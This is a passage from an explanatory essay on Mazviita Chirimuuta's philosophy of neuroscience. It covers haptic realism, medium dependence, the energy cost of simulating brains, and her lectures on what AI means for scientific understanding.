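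Chirimuuta agreed that idealisation alone does not settle the question. She replied that people know calculators compute because people made them to match the mathematics closely enough to be useful, and asked why anyone should suppose that evolution worked like a computer engineer. Sprevak suggested that it might have worked in a similar way, since animals have to solve fairly well-defined problems to survive and natural selection could have tuned their brains to solve them. The philosopher Mohan Matthen added that although no designer can say what the brain's states stand for, there may still be a correct way to interpret them as steps in a computation.

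Chirimuuta answered both by returning to the link between structure and function. Meteorologists do not think that a computer model of the weather reproduces the weather, because it captures only some of the relationships involved and none of the material. She found it implausible that the brain should be the only natural object for which such a model captures what is essential. But in making this comparison, she assumes part of what she needs to show. A simulated calculator still gives the right sums, and Sprevak and Matthen think that the brain may be more like a calculator than like the weather in this respect.

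She also said that her argument concerned digital computers, and that brains might be much closer to analogue ones, in which structure and function are more connected. This partly answers Burnston's complaint that she ignores analogue computation even though neuroscientists now describe the changing activity of whole populations of neurons as computing. It also makes her claim more modest, because someone who thinks the brain is an analogue computer can accept it. In the later symposium, Danielle Williams defends another compromise, that part of cognition is computation even if the brain does not literally carry out the steps in scientists' models.

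### Haptic realism

Most scientific realists hold that the best theories in a mature science are approximately true descriptions of a world that exists whether or not anyone studies it. On this view, if physicists have a successful theory of protons, then protons exist and are much as the theory describes them. Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for predicting observations and do not require them to describe anything unobservable.

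Chirimuuta calls her alternative haptic realism, after the Greek-derived word for active touch. She thinks scientific knowledge is like what a person learns by handling an object. Someone choosing where to cut a melon taps it and turns it over. The melon is real, and the person cannot choose how it resists the hand, but what they learn depends on how they handle it and what they want to do with it. In her view, the regularities in a model likewise come partly from the brain and partly from the experimenter's choices, and it is impossible to separate the two contributions.

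Haptic realism differs from ordinary realism because it does not treat a model's simple patterns as features that were in the brain all along. It also differs from the view that models are mere tools, because it holds that successful models work through contact with something real, and that not every simplification will work. Chirimuuta had already described colour as belonging to an interaction between perceiver and object, and she relied heavily on a comparison with colour vision when she introduced haptic realism in 2016.

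Realists often argue that the success of technology would be a miracle if scientific theories were not true. Chirimuuta replies that this argument assumes scientists discover truths first and engineers apply them later. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she argues that idealised models succeed because they pick out the few causes that people can use to control something. Scientists with different aims may therefore need different, even incompatible, models of the same system. She allows that sciences with little practical application, such as cosmology, may be exceptions.

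In the commentaries that Haueis describes, Zoe Drayson objects that this confuses how scientists acquire knowledge with what they end up knowing. The objection is strong. A person may have to tap a melon to find out that it is ripe, but it was ripe before they touched it. Drayson also thinks that a realist can accept very complicated and irregular theories, so the brain's complexity is not in itself a reason to give up realism.

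Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Chirimuuta prefers to remain neutral about whether ideal patterns, such as the "simple cell" of visual cortex, correspond to anything in the brain. But she also says that scientists interact with brains, and interaction is a causal notion. They argue that she must say whether this interaction is independent of human minds. They also see a tension between saying that brains literally contain neurons and saying that neurons are ideal patterns.

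### Representations, and other kinds of knowledge

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron in V1 "represents" an edge. A long chain of causes, including the light, the retina and the cells in between, connects the edge to the neuron's response. In *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), Chirimuuta argues that talk of representation lets researchers skip the chain and concentrate on the edge, which is what matters to the animal. She compares this to explaining a warbler's migration by the food at its destination rather than by changes in its hormones. The food explanation leaves out almost everything that happens inside the bird, but biologists need it to explain why warblers migrate at all.

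Chirimuuta does not say whether neural representations really exist. Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, thinks she should. He argues that if representations feature in so many good explanations, that is a reason to believe in them, at least cautiously. He also doubts that simplification is their main purpose. Cognitive scientists want to explain how behaviour relates to distant objects, so they have to talk about that relation whether or not it simplifies anything.

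Chirimuuta replied that she agreed about the purpose and that the simplification serves it. She stayed neutral partly for strategic reasons. Philosophers who believe in representations usually try to explain them in terms of a more basic science, and she did not want psychology and neuroscience to have to justify their vocabulary in this way. She would prefer to treat representation as a basic notion that needs no such justification. "At heart, I am a realist!" she added. Coelho Mollo answered that philosophers can study how representation fits with the rest of science without implying that its use depends on their approval.

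Tina Röck, in *Haptic Realism and Indigenous Ways of Knowing*, wanted to extend Chirimuuta's view. If scientific knowledge reflects a wish to control things, it may leave room for indigenous knowledge, which comes from living closely with a particular environment and may serve other ends. Chirimuuta was sympathetic but wary. European thinkers a century ago had drawn a similar contrast to belittle other cultures, and she wondered whether someone brought up in one way of thinking can fully adopt another.

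### Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced concreteness

The "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" is the philosopher A. N. Whitehead's name for mistaking an abstraction for the concrete thing it came from. Nicolás Hinrichs, another contributor to the later symposium, warns of this fallacy in research that records the brains of a therapist and a patient at the same time. Researchers may take synchrony between the two brains as a sign that therapy is working, without asking what was happening in the session when it occurred.

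In *The Details Might Just Matter*, Chirimuuta argues that people who expect computers to become conscious often make the same error. Researchers such as DiCarlo can study object recognition by comparing brains with networks that do the same task. She argues that this method cannot work for consciousness, because no current computer is conscious and computer scientists cannot say how one might become so. The features that brains and computers share therefore do not explain consciousness. She thinks it would be better to look at what only animals have, and that it could turn out to be crucial that brains consist of living, metabolising cells.

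This is reasonable advice about where to look, provided one agrees that present computers are not conscious. In her exchange with Carrie Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Chirimuuta defended the much stronger claim that the laws of nature, though not logic, rule out a standard digital computer with the general intelligence and sentience of an animal.

Figdor could not see what justified this. A tourist map, she argued, leaves out most of a town but still shows correctly where the landmarks are. A network might do the same for the brain, with extra terms for whatever it now omits, such as the work of glia. She also objected that Chirimuuta had assumed that consciousness needs whatever present networks lack, and said that a neuroscientist ought to explain which biological features matter and why.

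Chirimuuta replied that the units in artificial networks have no anatomy and that the networks include none of the brain's chemistry, though both matter to how brains work. She argued that function in biology depends on structure, as what a protein does depends on how it folds. In her view, a digital computer cannot reproduce everything the brain does because it can reproduce very few of the brain's structural properties. She was less certain whether neuromorphic hardware, which imitates features of nervous systems more closely, could do so, but her bet was "not all the way."

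She compared researchers trying to identify which features matter to someone who looks for lost keys only under a streetlight. The computational approach is the brightest light available, but the features that matter for consciousness are probably somewhere in the dark. She admitted that her training in vision science had not prepared her to say where to begin looking. Figdor's question therefore remains unanswered, and without an answer it is hard to establish that no digital computer could ever have those features.

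Zed Adams and Jake Browning find two arguments for the view that only living things have minds. One is that brains are too messy for a digital system to imitate, because so many of their processes are intertwined. The other is that brains are too neat, because they use energy far more efficiently than any computer. According to Haueis's summary, Adams and Browning ask which argument Chirimuuta accepts and whether the two are compatible. Her replies to Figdor rely mainly on the first.

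Burnston thinks Chirimuuta is inconsistent to say without qualification that computers could never be conscious, when she holds that every account of the brain is a simplification made for some purpose. She may be able to avoid the inconsistency, because in a footnote to the book she limits her account to exact scientific knowledge and leaves other kinds of knowledge open. But her argument against Figdor depends on a generalisation from biology about structure and function, which on her own view must also be a simplification.

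## How the work came to bear on debates about AI

Chirimuuta's doubts about computational accounts of the brain led to invitations to speak about AI. At the HowTheLightGetsIn festival in 2024, she joined the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and the novelist Cory Doctorow to discuss whether AI would replace human intelligence. She said in the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy lecturer to appear alongside thrilling speaker line up* (2024) that she looked forward to playing "the role of the AI sceptic".

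She then began lecturing on what AI reveals about science. She gave "Apocalyptic Technology" as Northeastern University London's *The Daniel C. Dennett Lecture in Culture and Technology* for 2025 and, on 28 November, as LSE's *Lakatos Award Lecture 2025* (2025). The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Centenary Lectures to look back over 100 years of philosophy* (2025) lists her lecture there for 29 January 2026. Her interview on the podcast Many Minds followed in November. Cooperrider's notes to the episode also mention "A mark of the noncognitive", a paper she published that year in *Biological Theory*.

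### Chess, soccer and brains

One topic of the interview was whether consciousness is more like chess or soccer. Chess is the same game on a wooden board, on a screen or by post, because only the positions and permitted moves matter, whereas soccer needs a ball and people to kick it. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" for this property of chess. A medium-independent process can run in any material with enough distinguishable states. Digital computing is the standard example, since anything that can reliably switch between two states can represent 0 and 1. If thinking is also medium-independent, it should be able to run in silicon as well as in living cells.

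The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini believes that the brain's computations are medium independent. One of his reasons is that the rate and timing of spikes matter to the brain, and other materials could reproduce both. Another is the success of convolutional networks as models of vision. In a 2022 comment on his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, Chirimuuta objected that spikes are closely connected with chemistry. A spike typically ends with the release of molecules at a synapse, and their effect depends on the shapes of particular proteins.

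She also argued that a simulation of living tissue always omits something, and that no one can safely assume the omitted details will not matter. Piccinini replied by pointing to simulated drug trials. Chirimuuta thought this missed the point, because nobody trusts such simulations enough to stop testing new drugs on living bodies.

The argument resumed in October 2024, when Chirimuuta commented on *The Physical Signature of Computation*, by Piccinini and Neal Anderson. She asked readers to imagine sending messages by the positions of sheep on a hillside. One way is to use electric fences to keep the sheep on set paths. The fences are expensive, but the code would work equally well with goats. The other way is to let the sheep roam while the sender and receiver gradually develop a code that suits how sheep move. This is cheaper and carries more information, but it depends on the terrain,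 the weather and how hungry the sheep are, and it would fail with goats. She thinks evolution works the second way.

Anderson and Piccinini replied that she had shown only that the way the brain carries out its computations depends on its material. They argued that this is true of every physical computer and does not prevent the same computations from running in another material. They also argued that how a system came about is irrelevant to whether it computes. They added that engineers had already built neuromorphic prototypes that recognise images far more efficiently than conventional digital processors.

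Anderson and Piccinini are right about the definition. If medium independence means only that some other material could in principle carry out the same computation, facts about neural chemistry cannot refute it. The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Anderson and Piccinini agree that the brain is not a digital computer, and argue that consciousness has aspects that are not computational. If so, a computer simulation of a brain would lack those aspects.

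Zoe Drayson also defended medium independence. Chirimuuta summarises her objection in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). Drayson accepts as obvious that the physical properties of neurons affect how they process information, just as conductivity matters in electronics, but she argues that computing means implementing a formal system, a set of abstract tokens and rules, and that no formal system depends on a particular material.

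Chirimuuta replies, much as she did to Sprevak, that digital computers, unlike brains, were built to implement formal systems. She argues that neuroscientists' abstract models do not show that the brain implements such a system. She adds that even if Drayson is right, knowing that silicon could run the same system would be little help if doing so took a data centre the size of Asia.

### Practical medium dependence

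She therefore proposed a different test, based on what people could actually build. A system is practically medium independent if people could feasibly implement a formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, such as metal instead of living cells, and if that description accounts for everything the system is known to be able to do. Otherwise it is practically medium dependent. "Feasibly" means with the resources humans can reasonably be expected to have, without unrealistic new technology. For brains, she considers only cognitive abilities, so a copy would not have to maintain cell membranes.

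A system can be medium independent in principle but not in practice. For example, one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers could in principle run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to be practically medium dependent, because ordinary machines could not match their speed. A system can therefore compute and still depend on its material. In this paper, she leaves open whether the brain computes.

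Present artificial neural networks meet the first condition, because they run on silicon, but not the second. They roughly model the brain's electrical signals and leave out the chemical ones, including those that govern how connections change. Chirimuuta therefore finds it unsurprising that they learn at very different rates from animals. A model that included every relevant molecule might meet the second condition but fail the first. Such simulations exist for small processes, but they need so much computing power that researchers cannot scale them up even to the circuit behind a single cognitive task. Chirimuuta relies on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who has documented the many molecular interactions that matter to cognition. Each neuron has a set of chemical sensors, and there seems to be no efficient way to reproduce what they do without the same chemistry.

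A machine that lacked even one minor human ability would fail the second condition. Chirimuuta allows for this by treating dependence as a matter of degree, and argues that the brain's dependence is strong.

### What evolution could afford

To explain why, she considers using a person's forearm to send signals. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit. But an arm can stop at any angle in between, so it can carry more if the receiver can tell the angles apart. With N distinguishable positions, the information per signal is

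bits = log₂ N

so 16 angles give 4 bits, and a two-position code would need four arms to match that. The finer code is easier to misread, and it is also harder to transfer, because a candle or a flag has no elbow. A code gains capacity by using the peculiarities of a particular object, and for the same reason it becomes difficult to use with anything else.

Engineers accept the waste in digital machines in return for precision and the ability to reprogram a computer without rebuilding it. They also use resources to protect the code from the rest of the machine. A laptop's temperature has no meaning in its calculations but can disturb the voltages that do, so the laptop needs fans to keep it cool.

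Animals had less energy to work with. The human brain accounts for about a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest, and neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain. Chirimuuta argues that brains therefore could not have evolved to leave most of their material's capacities unused and use more energy to keep them from interfering. Instead, evolution adapted chemical pathways that cells already had for other purposes. Most signalling in the brain uses local reactions that need little energy. Spikes need more, and are for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time.

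If that is right, there is no clear line between the properties of neurons that matter for thinking and those that merely keep the cells alive, so nobody could copy only the first set into silicon. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible. By human-like AGI she means a machine that gains the integrated abilities of a person, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms. Neuromorphic hardware is unlikely to achieve it either, because most of it also imitates spikes and leaves out the chemistry. The only feasible route she sees is to engineer living tissue, which she considers unrealistic at present.

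Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may develop, or may already have, an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. This greatly limits what her conclusion means for AI. A company that wants a machine to do a scientist's work does not need it to work as the scientist's brain does, and her argument gives no reason to think that such a machine is impossible.

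### How much a digital brain would cost

The argument about evolution makes it likely that brains use their chemistry to save energy, but it does not show that they use nearly all of that chemistry for thinking. Spikes are a partial exception. A neuron either fires or does not, which discards detail but lets a signal travel a long way without fading. Evolution has therefore sometimes favored signals that resist disturbance over signals that carry more detail. Chirimuuta acknowledges that the need to control noise limits how much of its material a brain can exploit, but she does not say by how much.

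The larger gap in the argument is the step from saying that a digital copy would be inefficient to saying that it would be infeasible. Chirimuuta cites a comparison between the brain, which runs on about 17 watts, and a large computing cluster, which uses about 2 megawatts, or about 118,000 times as much. The cluster can run many jobs at once, so the comparison does not measure the power needed to reproduce a brain. Even so, a digital brain 118,000 times less efficient than a living one would use no more power than a cluster that already exists. One a billion times less efficient would need 17 gigawatts, about the output of seventeen large nuclear reactors. At a trillion times, it would use roughly as much energy as the whole world does now.

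Her conclusion therefore depends on how much computing power it would take to simulate the chemical as well as the electrical signalling in a circuit. She does not have that figure, but says researchers could still estimate it. Until they do, it is unclear whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to physical impossibility. For now, she has given a good reason to expect that the simulation would take a lot of computing power, but not that it would take too much to be feasible.

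The resources required also depend on how much detail the copy needs, and Chirimuuta cites some evidence against her view. In 2018 Anton Arkhipov and colleagues compared a detailed model of a circuit in the visual cortex with an extremely simplified one, which she says did surprisingly well. A model can reproduce a circuit's responses without learning or adapting as the circuit does, so this result does not meet her second condition. But it suggests that a drastically simplified model can still reproduce some of what neurons do.

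*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes simulating a brain from duplicating one. A simulation of a forest fire shares a mathematical structure with the fire, but nothing burns. A duplicate must also have the relevant physical properties and work through the relevant causes. It need not copy everything. An artificial heart, for example, can duplicate a heart without being made of muscle. On this account, some analogue neuromorphic chips could duplicate neural structures, but only relative to simple models of neural computation. Chirimuuta would object that simple models leave out the chemistry. Answering her would require showing that a model without chemistry can account for the abilities in question.

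### AI and the limits of science

Chirimuuta's lectures concern the use of AI in science. She uses "apocalyptic" in its original sense of a revelation, and she told her Royal Institute audience that deep learning had revealed an article of faith among scientists, who generally assume that people can, in principle, understand everything in nature. Her laboratory experience had shown her how much research depended on that assumption, and the success of deep networks in V1 research made her doubt it.

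She then asked what had ever justified it. In the seventeenth century, the justification was theological. Galileo believed that God had put mathematics into the design of the universe and given people minds able to grasp it. A naturalist, who rejects supernatural explanations, cannot appeal to God. If human minds evolved because they helped people survive, there is no particular reason to expect them to understand whatever they find. Chirimuuta credits Friedrich Nietzsche with seeing that science without this faith may turn into technology, a way of controlling the world without understanding it.

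This history explains where the belief came from better than it shows that the belief is now unjustified. Scientists can also point out that looking for intelligible laws has often worked over several centuries, though that record is weaker support for the belief when applied to brains than to planets. Edward Harcourt, who chaired the lecture, also objected that someone can reject the supernatural and still accept that people will never explain everything. Chirimuuta answered that most people think of the supernatural as inherently mysterious. That may be so, but a naturalist can still believe that some ordinary physical things are too complicated for humans to understand.

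In the lecture, she also discussed two groups of biologists who respond to AI in opposite ways. The group she calls accelerationists see organisms as machines that engineers can redesign, and some hope to extend life indefinitely. She compared mind uploading to a secular version of going to heaven. Organicists reply that living things produce and maintain themselves, so some things are good or bad for them, which gives them purposes no machine has. Chirimuuta did not settle the dispute, but she found the organicists' view more life-affirming. She also thought they paid too much attention to the individual organism and had yet to explain how people come to share values or care about others.

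In mathematics, people have since come to understand something an AI found. On 8 November 2026, Aaronson announced, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the proof of a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, quantum computers have no enormous advantage over classical ones in how much of the input they need to read to answer a yes-or-no question. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, had worked to understand the proof and organised it into four main steps, which they connected to existing mathematics. They used AI models to help.

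Such understanding is not automatic. A month earlier, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs of 372 new results from OpenAI. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, could not read one of the proofs without AI help.

A proof is also an easier case than a brain, because it consists of steps that a person can follow, whereas a network trained to predict a V1 cell's responses contains no such argument. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof therefore doesn't undermine her trade-off between prediction and understanding for predictive models. But it counts against the broader worry that scientists who hand work to AI will stop understanding the results, since AI helped with both discovering the result and understanding it.

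Chirimuuta told her audience that predictive models become harder to understand as they get larger, though she acknowledged that others in the field are more optimistic about reverse-engineering them. She also said that a model that predicts well could lead an inquisitive scientist to hypotheses they would not otherwise have considered. An opaque model could then contribute to understanding even if nobody ever explained how it works.

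### Agents, pupils and energy

Answering questions after the lecture, Chirimuuta called the word "agent" a good marketing ploy when applied to AI. She said it refers to software that does things on a computer without the user's knowledge or control, and that the real agent is the human who programmed it. She accepted that such systems can do things their designers did not build them to do, but said many complex systems are unpredictable without having the autonomy of a living thing. This is a good objection to treating software as if it were alive, but it is less effective against engineers who call a program an agent simply because it can pursue a task without step-by-step instructions.

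She was more worried about schoolchildren. She had read a news report about pupils asking ChatGPT questions they would once have had to think about or research. She said a child may see little point in finding anything out if a machine seems to have all the answers already. She suspects that curiosity depends more on culture and education than people assume, and that later generations could be less curious. One news report is weak evidence for so large a change, and she presented it only as a concern.

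Chirimuuta praised AI's ability to find patterns in data with too many dimensions for people to visualise, and called the usefulness of better weather forecasts unquestionable. But she objected to the environmental harm of building AI models and then using them as toys, for things people could do themselves with a little more effort or a skilled friend's help. In her 2026 paper, she cited an estimate that data manipulation accounted for 5 to 15% of the world's energy use in 2022. That figure covers computing in general, so it does not show how much energy goes to the uses of AI she thinks people could do without.
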